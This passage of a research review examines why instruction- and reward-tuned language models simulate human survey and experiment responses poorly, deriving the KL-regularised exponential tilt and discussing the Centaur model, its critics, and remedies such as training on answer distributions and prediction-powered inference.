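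The effect depended on the subject. Tuned models were about as likely as base models to give an opinion on political parties and keep it consistent with the prompt. They were far more reluctant to give an opinion on people with a different favourite colour, although that subject is much less sensitive. When Lyman and colleagues asked for opinions about cargo shorts, tuned models were slightly better than base models at staying consistent with the description. This fits other research they cite, in which tuned models were better at playing people with unusual combinations of traits and views.

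These prompts stated the attitude the model should express, so the test needed no human data. Lyman and colleagues then repeated Argyle's four-word task with backstories from 1,322 survey respondents and compared the models' words with those the respondents had written. They dropped both versions of one small model that could rarely do the task.

Tuned models used more positive words and fewer negative ones than people did. The base models had erred in the other direction, so tuning overcorrected the average. The base models' words were also less extreme than people's, and tuning made them even less extreme. Both people and base models described Republicans in negative terms more often than Democrats, and tuning largely removed this gap. A developer may consider this fairer, but a pollster relying on the tuned models would underestimate how differently people describe the two parties.

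Tuning improved the simulation in other respects. The base models mentioned social groups too often, while the tuned models did so at a rate closer to people's. In all but one pair, the writer's party was about as easy to identify from the tuned model's words as from human words, or at least closer to that level than with the base model. Most of the tuned models stopped after four words, while the base models usually kept writing. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for every silicon sample, and that researchers should test both on their own task.

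### How researchers obtain the answers

Lyman and colleagues changed the models but kept the task much the same. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting an answer from the same model. They used ten open models to generate 32 million simulated responses to four surveys, covering the 2016 US election, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and American views on social change.

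Some of the methods used the probabilities of the first words or letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Others had the model write one of the permitted answers, with or without reasoning first, or give a percentage for each. In the rest, the model answered freely and then classified its own text.

The method used to get answers from the models made a large difference. In the 2017 German data, forcing the model to write a permitted answer scored 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, at predicting individuals' votes than reading the first token's probabilities. The gain was 0.22 for the 2025 election, which took place after most of the models' training data had been published. Adding reasoning did not consistently help.

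Some real respondents were strong Democrats who voted for Trump, which no reasonable prediction from their backstories would get right. The researchers therefore also compared the answers of whole groups, such as women or residents of one state, and found that verbalised distributions gave the most consistently accurate results. Their total variation distance from people's answers was 0.30 lower than that of first-token probabilities in the 2025 German data. For the 2016 US election, it was 0.03 lower, which was not statistically significant.

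Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options and replaced full answers with letters, then measured how often a model's predictions stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the larger models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with verbalised distributions and 0.74 when they had to write a permitted answer. Some of a model's apparent lack of opinion may therefore come from how researchers read its answers.

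All ten models were tuned, so the experiment can't show whether tuning helps or harms. As in SimBench, reading token probabilities worked poorly for the tuned models, so comparing them with their base models could give a different result under another method.

### Newer assistants

Even with better methods, assistants do not reliably reproduce people's survey answers. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 a person's demographic profile and asked how that person had answered a survey question. Without special training, the assistants were right 33% to 35% of the time on the US General Social Survey and 45% to 53% of the time on a Chinese survey of household incomes. Showing them three examples beforehand raised these figures by only about a percentage point.

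A perfect score was impossible, because people with the same profile give different answers. But small models that the researchers trained on survey data reached about 51% on the American survey, so the assistants missed patterns in people's answers.

The errors also suggest that the models' answers vary too little. On the Chinese survey, DeepSeek-R1 was right 45% of the time but scored only 5% on a measure that gives equal weight to each possible answer, including the rare ones. Lin, Yuan and colleagues attribute such low scores to assistants predicting the midpoint for everyone as a safe guess. In a separate task, the assistants classified a person's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. Without examples, Claude was right 28% of the time, worse than choosing at random among the three.

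More recent models have the same weaknesses. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey, with 30 simulated versions of each. They asked about the effects of immigration and whether various kinds of behaviour are justifiable, giving the model the questions either in small batches or all at once. Asking them all at once cost half as much and was at least as accurate. With both methods, the average answers were moderately close to the participants', but the simulated answers varied too little.

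Lam and colleagues also examined which opinions go together. They mapped the possible answers, placing two close together if the same people tended to give both, and compared the simulation's map with the real survey's. The two maps looked little alike. A simulated population can therefore get the average view on each question roughly right while combining those views in ways that real people don't. GPT-3 did much better in a similar test by Argyle, but it was given eleven of each person's real answers.

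Assistants seem to do better when a study needs only the direction and relative size of differences between averages. Lyman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues in which results from GPT-4's simulated respondents correlated at 0.85 with human results across 476 experimental treatments. The simulation could still have exaggerated the size of the effects.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where researchers would then test any interesting results on people. Confirming a hypothesis is more demanding. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that adjusting prompts or retraining a model until its answers resemble people's gives no formal statistical guarantee. A simulation that matched last year's survey could still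 be wrong about a question that people haven't yet been asked.

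## Why tuning would have these effects

Populations simulated with tuned models tend to give too many correct answers, disagree too little and favour views that raters approve of. Reward training could produce all three effects, because it raises the probability of whatever earns the reward. But this doesn't explain why rewarding good assistant answers should change the answers of simulated people, or how much of these effects comes from how researchers measure them.

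### The exponential tilt

Suppose a base model simulates people answering a yes-or-no question, and 30% of them get it right. A developer then gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. If training only maximised the average reward, the best possible model would be right every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that, in general, maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie, even when the reward is perfect.

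Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after tuning, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

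The best $\pi$ follows in three steps:

1. Rewrite each reward as $r(y)=\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The two sums then combine into $-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}}$.
2. The terms $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, $Z$, and call the resulting distribution $\pi^*$. The objective becomes $\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$.
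3. Tuning can't change $\beta\ln Z$. The remaining sum is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is smallest when they are equal.

The best tuned model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

This is an exponential tilt of the starting model, since it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is $e^2=7.39$ for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. The share of correct answers rises from 30% to

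$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39+0.7}=76\%.$$

The table compares this result with leaving the model alone and with making it right every time.

| Share correct | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 76% | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the factor to 54.6 and the share of correct answers to 96%. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 instead gives a share of 54%, which is closer to an even split than the original 30%. A mild tilt can therefore make answers both more varied and less human-like, and measuring only entropy would not reveal the loss of human-likeness.

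Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which revises a prior belief using evidence. Here the starting model is the prior and the reward acts as the evidence. Their proof identifies the target distribution of training, but not how close real training gets to it. Developers often stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started.

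### Near-unanimity from small differences in reward

The ratio between any two answers under the tilt is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to show that training can destroy variety even when it works perfectly. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-rewarded one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio doesn't change, so one that started out rare compared with the other stays that way.

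This could explain unanimity on questions that have no correct answer. A reward model will seldom give the same score to kissing a film star and to taking $50, and if the penalty is weak, even a trivial difference in score makes the tuned model choose the higher-scoring option almost every time. Text-davinci-003 chose the kiss 520 times out of 520, as the formula predicts. But OpenAI has not published the settings it used, so the match is only suggestive.

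*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect model of people's preferences would not solve the problem. Suppose 70% of people prefer a response that suggests coffee to one that suggests tea. The standard reward model scores the coffee response higher, by an amount that corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. With $\beta$ at 1, tuning multiplies the starting model's odds of suggesting coffee rather than tea by 7/3, so the final odds depend on the starting odds.

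| Starting model's share for coffee | Share after tuning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

Tuning reproduces a 70–30 split in preferences only if the starting model favoured neither response. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model does not reflect the minority's preference at all. They show that replacing the KL penalty with others from the same mathematical family does not remove the bias that the starting model introduces. In their experiments, the starting model often gave almost all of the probability to one of two responses it had produced to the same prompt. They suspect that length differences are partly responsible, because each extra word lowers a response's total probability.

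Shapira and colleagues cite preference collapse to explain why tuned models predict people badly, but the proof supports this explanation less than the name suggests. In the proof's extreme case, the minority's response had disappeared before reward training began, so the proof doesn't explain why a model would become narrower than its base model. The preferences are also for responses people want to receive, which may differ from the ones they would give. Someone who would guess that the human body has 190 bones probably still wants an assistant to say 206. A model that matched such preferences perfectly would be far too accurate to simulate a participant.

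The tilt also doesn't explain the effect of learning from examples, the stage that accounted for about half of the variety the Mistral model lost in Liu's study. Tulu 3 regained variety in the stages after it. Reward training therefore can't be the only source of narrowing, and it doesn't always narrow a model noticeably.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking objectives

Learning from examples instead minimises the forward KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The forward divergence averages over people's answers and heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people say. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own answers and penalises it for saying things that people rarely say. Researchers call the forward divergence mass-covering and the reverse divergence mode-seeking, where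 a mode is a peak in a distribution.

In the invented bones example, the crowd split 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%, and Model A put 97% on the correct answer, 206. Its forward divergence from the crowd is 1.10 and its reverse divergence is 0.56. A model that always answered 206 would have a reverse divergence of only 0.69, but its forward divergence would be infinite because it gives no probability to answers that half the crowd chose.

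Pretraining and instruction tuning both minimise the forward divergence from their training text. A model can therefore lose human errors during instruction tuning just by matching the carefully chosen examples. Reward training, as Korbak and colleagues show, minimises the reverse divergence from the tilted distribution, so it penalises the model less for dropping some acceptable answers.

Psych-201's score, the average negative log-likelihood, differs from the forward divergence only by a constant that is the same for every model. Binz and colleagues therefore tested the models on the kind of measure that pretraining minimises. This may help base models, but the test is still fair because a simulator should give a reasonable probability to everything people do.

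Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the divergence matters. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning models to the reverse divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual contrast between the two directions applies mainly to models too inflexible to match their target. A flexible model can reach the same target by minimising either divergence, and they find that the size of the rewards and the strength of the penalty usually matter more than the direction. Using a forward divergence for the penalty doesn't guarantee variety, because it changes the target.

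Developers do not always want varied answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one for training a small Qwen model in mathematics. This is probably because the forward penalty left the answers too varied for mathematics.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which inflexibility does matter. When rewards are only 0 or 1, weakening the penalty moves the target towards the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. His toy model generates sequences of three symbols and earns a reward if the first and last match. Each symbol depends only on the one before, so the model has no record of the first symbol when it generates the third. Nine of the 27 possible sequences earn the reward.

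With $\beta$ at 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal target gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. This model can easily earn the reward by repeating a symbol, but it cannot cover all nine sequences. Dymetman predicts qualitatively, without proof, that large language models will collapse for similar reasons.

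### What the reward favours

The tilt can change which answer is most common, whereas only narrowing a model's answers would not. In the yes-or-no example, the wrong answer starts ahead by 70% to 30%, and any $\beta$ below 1.18 puts the correct one ahead. Flattening the tuned model's probabilities could bring the correct answer from 76% back towards 50%, but never to its original 30%. A change in the most common answer is consistent with the lower accuracy of tuned models in Psych-201, which overconfidence alone would not cause.

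Raters tend to approve of answers that are correct, fair and polite, but Korbak and colleagues report that the raters who helped to train InstructGPT agreed with each other only 72% of the time. A standard reward model gives each response a single score despite this disagreement, so tuning favours what raters approve of on the whole. This would produce the normative bias that Shapira and colleagues describe, since raters would not endorse bluffing or retaliation.

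Several findings fit this explanation. Tuned models described political parties more positively than people did, and text-davinci-003 moved towards the opinions of liberals. In the game where a buyer decides whether to believe a seller, the base models' lead was 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality, but only 2.3 to 1 when the seller did not. This difference would be expected if tuned models underestimated people's distrust, because a seller who knows the quality can lie about it. However, few pairs of models passed the filters in this game, and Shapira and colleagues conclude only that base models seem to capture the strategic use of information better.

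Other findings do not fit this explanation. Instruction tuning strengthened the certainty effect and belief bias, although raters have no obvious reason to approve of faulty logic. Participants simulated by text-davinci-002 agreed on a wrong answer, that dogs have 38 chromosomes. A reward for correct answers can't explain this, because it would have left the wrong answers in their original proportions to one another. The agreement might have arisen because graders could not spot the mistake, or because training favoured whatever answer the model already found most likely. Tuned models also often did worse in tests of reading times, where it is unclear what raters could have approved or disapproved of.

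### Answering as an assistant and as someone else

The tilt applies separately to each prompt. If nobody rewarded or penalised Ms. Huang's answers to a questionnaire, all of them would have the same reward, and the formula would leave her as likely to say 190 as before. The tilt harms simulation only if the reward for correct answers from an assistant carries over to her answers, and the theory does not predict how far it will.

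Tuning may change which writer the model imitates. A base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of writer produced the text, and its predictions in effect average over several kinds. Suppose assistants answer a question correctly 99% of the time and ordinary people 30% of the time. If the base model assigns a 5% probability to the writer being an assistant, it will be right about 33% of the time. If tuning raises that probability to 80%, the model will be right about 85% of the time. It could still imitate ordinary people as well as before, but would do so much less often.

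This explanation fits the Bayesian view of tuning, since a long series of correct and polite answers is good evidence that the writer is an assistant. The explanation predicts that tuned models will fail to stay in other roles, and that a clear enough description of someone else will make them give human-like answers again.

Lyman and colleagues found that tuned models slip out of role. The chat template, a strong cue that an assistant is answering, also made instruction-tuned models worse at predicting people's behaviour in Psych-201. But some tuned models can change their behaviour to suit the subject. GPT-4o predicted less rational choices when the gamblers were monkeys, and text-davinci-002 simulated people who turned down unfair offers.

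However, prompting tuned models to act as other people has not reliably restored human-like answers. Shapira and colleagues asked both base and tuned models to act as someone naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional. The base models still won 94% to 96% of the comparisons in every role. These counts don't show whether any role narrowed the gap, but no role came close to reversing it.

The effect of a longer history is a more serious problem for this explanation. Each round adds more of the person's decisions to the prompt, and so more evidence that the player is not an assistant. If the tuned models were only imitating the wrong writer, they should catch up as the game goes on. In bargaining they instead lost their early lead, though this may be partly because the mix of offers was different in later rounds. Even so, tuning seems to affect how a model predicts people, as well as how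 readily it writes as an assistant.

A direct test would train two copies of a base model with the same rewards for assistant answers, and also reward one of them for realistic mistakes when the prompt asks it to play a particular person. If that copy stayed accurate as an assistant and became more human-like in other roles, the conflict would come from where developers apply the reward, not from truthfulness itself.

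### Measurement

Some of the gap between base and tuned models may come from how researchers obtain the answers. If all of it did, giving each model its best format and correcting its overconfident probabilities would close the gap. But base models kept a clear lead in repeated games when both models received the same format, and overconfidence can't explain the largest gaps there. Tuned models also gave too few negative opinions in free text, where the probabilities of answer letters aren't used.

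The tilt may explain why the method makes such a large difference in SimBench. After reward training, the probability of an answer depends on how good it is as a reply, as well as on how often people give it. When a model states percentages, however, its reply describes how opinion is divided. If half of a population knows the number of bones, "50%" is the correct answer, and a reward for accuracy favours it. The same training could therefore make a model better at estimating how a population would answer, but worse at answering as one of its members.

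This would explain why the larger tuned models did well in Hu and colleagues' tests when they stated percentages, but much worse when the researchers read the probabilities they gave to the answer letters. It would also fit the positive direct effect of tuning in the mediation analysis. It does not explain the losses on questions that divide people, where a tuned model that stated accurate percentages should have done just as well.

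### Lost or unexpressed knowledge of human error

A pure tilt would not erase any knowledge. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best distribution under a KL penalty keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could produce. A researcher who knew the reward and $\beta$ could reverse the tilt. In the example, dividing the tuned model's odds of a correct answer by 7.39 turns 76% back into 30%.

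In the proof, this result is titled "avoidance of mode collapse", but GX-Chen and colleagues say that the same kind of training is designed to collapse. Both can be right, because a probability can be above zero and still too small to matter. With $\beta$ at 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, a wrong answer that began at a probability of 70% would end up at about 1 in $10^{434}$.

Some knowledge of human error survives tuning. The model that Jiang and colleagues used could predict weak students better than it could imitate them, and large tuned models can state roughly how a population divides. Tuning may still have removed some of this knowledge, since none of the tests compared what prompting could elicit from a tuned model with what its base model had learned.

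Reasoning training provides evidence that real tuning does more than tilt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning training often raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt but lowers the share it solves at least once in many attempts. A pure tilt towards correct answers could not lower the second share, because it would make a correct answer more likely on every problem.

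Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems. On average, it will solve 50% of them with one attempt at each and nearly 100% with ten. If training raises its chance to 100% on one problem and lowers it to 10% on the other, the average rises to 55% for one attempt but falls to 83% for ten. Training has suppressed some correct solutions along with the wrong ones. It may be at least as likely to suppress human-like mistakes, which earn no reward.

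The tilt should similarly leave the hardest questions the hardest if a correct answer always earns the same reward, because tuning then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question. An assistant playing a pupil should therefore be too accurate, but its hardest questions should be the same as its base model's. In Balog and Bakken's study, the correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils was only 0.24. This figure is unreliable because the simulated pupils made few mistakes. If it is roughly right, either tuning changed which questions were hardest or the base model already differed from real pupils in this respect.

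## Attempts to recover human-like behaviour

One way to make a model more human-like again is to train it on what people did, including their mistakes. If this makes the model better at predicting people, the loss of human-likeness comes from what developers currently train for rather than from tuning itself.

Success with a base model shows that tuning can help, but it doesn't show that an existing assistant can regain the human-like behaviour it lost, or that it would stay truthful if it did.

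### Training on people's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model made by training the base version of Llama-3.1-70B on the Psych-101 dataset. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making.

They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer of the model:

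$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2.$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $Y$ is its output, $W$ contains the original weights, $L_1$ and $L_2$ contain the new ones, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, $W$ has about 67 million weights. $L_1$ and $L_2$ together have 131,072, because $L_1$ has eight columns and $L_2$ has eight rows. Across the whole model, there were 0.15% as many new weights as original ones.

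Training repeated four steps:

1. The model reads the transcript of one person's session, such as a series of choices between two slot machines.
2. At each choice, it assigns probabilities to what comes next.
3. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the person's actual choice. The instructions and the outcomes don't count.
4. The training program adjusts $L_1$ and $L_2$ to reduce the loss.

When the person chose the worse machine, the model does better if it predicted that choice. The process took about five days on one graphics card.

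Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than Llama did in every experiment the researchers compared. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama, which means the typical probability assigned to a person's actual response rose from 56% to 64%. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks averaged 0.56.

Binz and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that other developers had tuned for instruction following, reasoning, or a mixture of purposes that included role-play. None predicted human behaviour better than the base model. Further training alone was therefore not enough to improve predictions, and what the training rewarded seems to have made the difference.

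The improvement carried over to some unfamiliar experiments. After training on a learning task about spaceships, Centaur predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. It also predicted answers to logic problems, a subject excluded from its training data. But on a long planning task, its advantage over Llama was not statistically significant.

In a larger test using Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.28 in Cohen's d on tasks that Centaur had not trained on. The standard error was 0.10, so the plausible range is roughly 0.08 to 0.48. Ordinary instruction tuning, by comparison, produced an average loss of 0.11. They concluded that post-training can help.

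This is good evidence that tuning doesn't always make models less human-like. However, some of the gain may have come from learning the format, because both collections use the same style of transcript and a model loses points for any probability it gives to words that aren't permitted answers.

Centaur did less well on SimBench, a different kind of test. It scored higher than its base model but only about half as high as the ordinary tuned version. Centaur had learned to continue one person's record, whereas SimBench questions are about a whole group and come with no record. Training on human behaviour doesn't necessarily make a model good at every kind of simulation.

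### Centaur's truthfulness

Binz and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, so they measured truthfulness and human-likeness in the same model. Centaur, the version of Llama trained on people's choices, did significantly better than the original Llama (p = 0.021). If truthfulness and human-likeness were in direct conflict, this training should have made the model repeat more popular falsehoods. Centaur's scores on five other tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, did not differ significantly from Llama's.

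The improvement is weak evidence because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The safer conclusion is that Centaur became more human-like without becoming noticeably less truthful. This fits its results on CogBench, where it moved closer to people on all ten measures of behaviour, five of them significantly, and also performed better on the tasks.

However, the comparison was with a base model, which had no assistant training for the fine-tuning to undo. It therefore does not show whether Centaur is as truthful as the tuned Llama, or whether the tuned Llama would have stayed truthful after the same training. Most of the experiments in Psych-101 also have nothing to do with popular misconceptions, so a model can learn from them that people choose badly between slot machines without becoming more likely to say that a falling penny can kill.

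### Criticism of Centaur

Much of the criticism concerns how Centaur makes its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had done best. In one condition they removed the instructions. In another they replaced them with an instruction to choose J every time, whatever came before or after. In the most extreme condition, Centaur received only the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

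Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions or with the false ones, and on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, instead of understanding the task. Xie and Zhu had made a similar argument in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

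Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so these results don't show that it ignores instructions. The false instruction to press J every time is also an odd test for a model that predicts people, because the rest of the transcript shows someone who plainly isn't doing that, and a good forecaster would disregard the instruction. The cognitive models were at a disadvantage too, because Binz and colleagues had fitted one set of parameters to all participants, so these models were less able to adapt to each person.

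Still, Binz and colleagues' results suggest that Centaur depends heavily on earlier responses. In experiments on gambles and on choosing between sooner and later rewards, it exceeded the estimated limit for predictions based on the question alone, which exists because people answer inconsistently. When it had to predict each response without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models, at about half that limit. Researchers who simulate new participants have no earlier responses to provide.

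Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested what happens in that situation. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole session, in which the model continues from its own earlier choices. If someone chooses the left-hand machine 55 times and then the right-hand one 45 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a session generated by that rule never switches machines.

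In the first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted human choices better than the ordinary Llama did, but adapted less well when it played alone. In some of its 32 sessions, it never switched machines. The ordinary Llama's switching looked more realistic.

The standard of comparison here was not human data. Namazova and colleagues generated it with a simple learning rule,

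$$V \leftarrow V + 0.5\,(r - V),$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of a machine and $r$ is the latest reward. One failure to pay halves the estimate, so the simulated player soon gives up on a machine that has stopped paying. People also switch after several rounds, but this task can't show exactly how far Centaur was from them.

It is also unclear which version of Llama did better. The paper's main text describes the comparison models as base models, but the supplement describes them as Instruct models, Meta's name for its tuned versions. If the supplement is right, an ordinary assistant model learned more realistically than a model trained on human choices.

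The second task did use human data, but the two research groups disagree about the results. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur's behaviour the way it affects people's. Similar earnings can hide this difference, because a player can explore as much as people do overall but at different times.

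The third task was a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on. Participants must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people did, which is the opposite of hyper-accuracy. It both stuck to the old rule and lost track of the current one. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

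Other critics dispute that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections while acknowledging that Centaur's predictions are remarkably good. These objections matter more to psychologists who want an explanation than to anyone who only needs realistic participants because, as Namazova and colleagues point out, a simulator can be useful without explaining anything.

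Researchers who use Centaur have responded mainly by narrowing the claim. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) defends Centaur as a source of simulated data that are often hard to distinguish from human data, but adds that researchers must keep checking any simulator against people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulations to look for theories of how people choose between options with several numerical attributes.

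The latter paper gives three likely reasons why the simulations worked. The task was close to one in Centaur's training data. Participants got no feedback, so the model could not improve by learning the correct answers. Each choice was independent of the others, which avoided the long sequences that had caused trouble for Namazova and colleagues. The case for recruiting people instead is stronger for tasks that are further from these conditions.

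### Training on a spread of answers

Surveys allow a more direct remedy, because researchers know what share of a group gave each answer and can make those shares the target. A simple version works like this:

1. Give the model a description of the group and a question.
2. Read the probability $q_i$ that it assigns to each answer.
3. Compute the loss, $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the group that chose answer $i$.
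4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with other questions.

Each training step pushes the model's internal score for an answer in proportion to $p_i - q_i$. In the invented bones example, 50% of the crowd chose 206 and Model A gave it 97%, so the push on 206 is −0.47. The push on 106, which 20% of people chose and the model gave 1%, is +0.19. The pushes reach zero when the model's probabilities equal the crowd's shares. Training on individual responses, as with Centaur, has the same target, whereas a reward for correct answers would keep pushing towards 206.

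*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews several uses of survey and experimental data. One team trained models to match country-level answers, and the models also improved on questions and countries outside the training data. Another team used about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants to train two fairly small models, whose errors on unseen experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain made up for the effects of earlier tuning, because that would also require a comparison with the original base models.

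Choi and colleagues then asked how much a small pilot survey can achieve. Their data came from 1,466 South Koreans who had rated 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. The researchers used 74 of these people as the pilot and tried to reproduce the answers of the rest. They gave the simulations each person's age, politics, news sources and attitudes to evidence.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 (not accurate at all) to 4 (very accurate). A larger difference means participants were better at telling true claims from false ones.

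| Source of ratings | False claims | True claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.04 | 3.13 | 1.09 |
| Prompt, all claims at once | 1.77 | 3.45 | 1.68 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 2.01 | 2.98 | 0.97 |
| Prompt with five pilot participants, all at once | 2.06 | 3.28 | 1.22 |
| Prompt with five pilot participants, one at a time | 2.02 | 3.13 | 1.11 |
| Trained model, writing its answers | 1.57 | 3.21 | 1.64 |
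| Trained model with a separate classifier | 2.01 | 3.23 | 1.22 |

When the model rated all the claims at once, its simulated Koreans judged truth much more accurately than real Koreans did, which is another case of hyper-accuracy. Asking about one claim at a time removed this excess accuracy without any training. Adding five examples from the pilot made the simulated averages almost match the real ones.

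But a prompt could almost match the human averages and still get the spread of scores wrong. The Wasserstein distance measured the gap between real and simulated participants in how well they told true claims from false ones. It was 0.41 points for the prompt with almost exact averages and 0.17 for the model with a separate classifier, a small added component that picks one of the permitted ratings.

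Training doesn't always help. The other trained model, which differed only in writing out its ratings as text, was nearly as over-accurate as the simplest prompt. Choi and colleagues trained each version once, on one pilot sample, so the ranking might change with another attempt.

Even the best version only weakly predicted how well each person distinguished true claims from false ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the real figures, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. It also seemed to reproduce conservatives' answers less faithfully, although with only 215 conservatives the estimate is very uncertain.

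The study did not measure the trained models' own truthfulness. This would be worth checking because the training data include ratings from people who accepted false medical claims. A model that learns to give those ratings for a described participant might also become more likely to endorse the claims when a user asks about them directly.

### Correcting the results instead of the model

A pilot survey can also correct a simulation without changing the model. The method, prediction-powered inference, compares simulated and real answers for the people in the pilot, then adjusts the average for everyone else:

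$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{others}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{pilot}}\right).$$

The first term is the real average in the pilot. The term in brackets is the simulated average for everyone else minus the simulated average for the pilot, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that difference. Suppose the people in the pilot rate a claim 2.10 on average, and the model predicts 1.70 for them and 1.75 for everyone else. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the estimate is 2.10 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2.13. Subtracting one simulated average from the other cancels the model's general tendency to rate the claim too low.

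In Choi and colleagues' data, the correction moved the average rating of false claims under the simplest prompt from 1.77 to 2.12, much closer to the real average of 2.04. It made some already accurate estimates slightly worse, because a pilot of 74 people has errors of its own. The correction also produces only an average, so someone who wants simulated individuals, for example to practise interviewing, still needs a model that behaves realistically.

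### Interviews and hyper-rationality

If a simulation is unrealistic because the model knows too little about each person, more information should help. Adding age and nationality made almost no difference in Psych-201, but *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* tested much richer information. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the main measures two weeks later.

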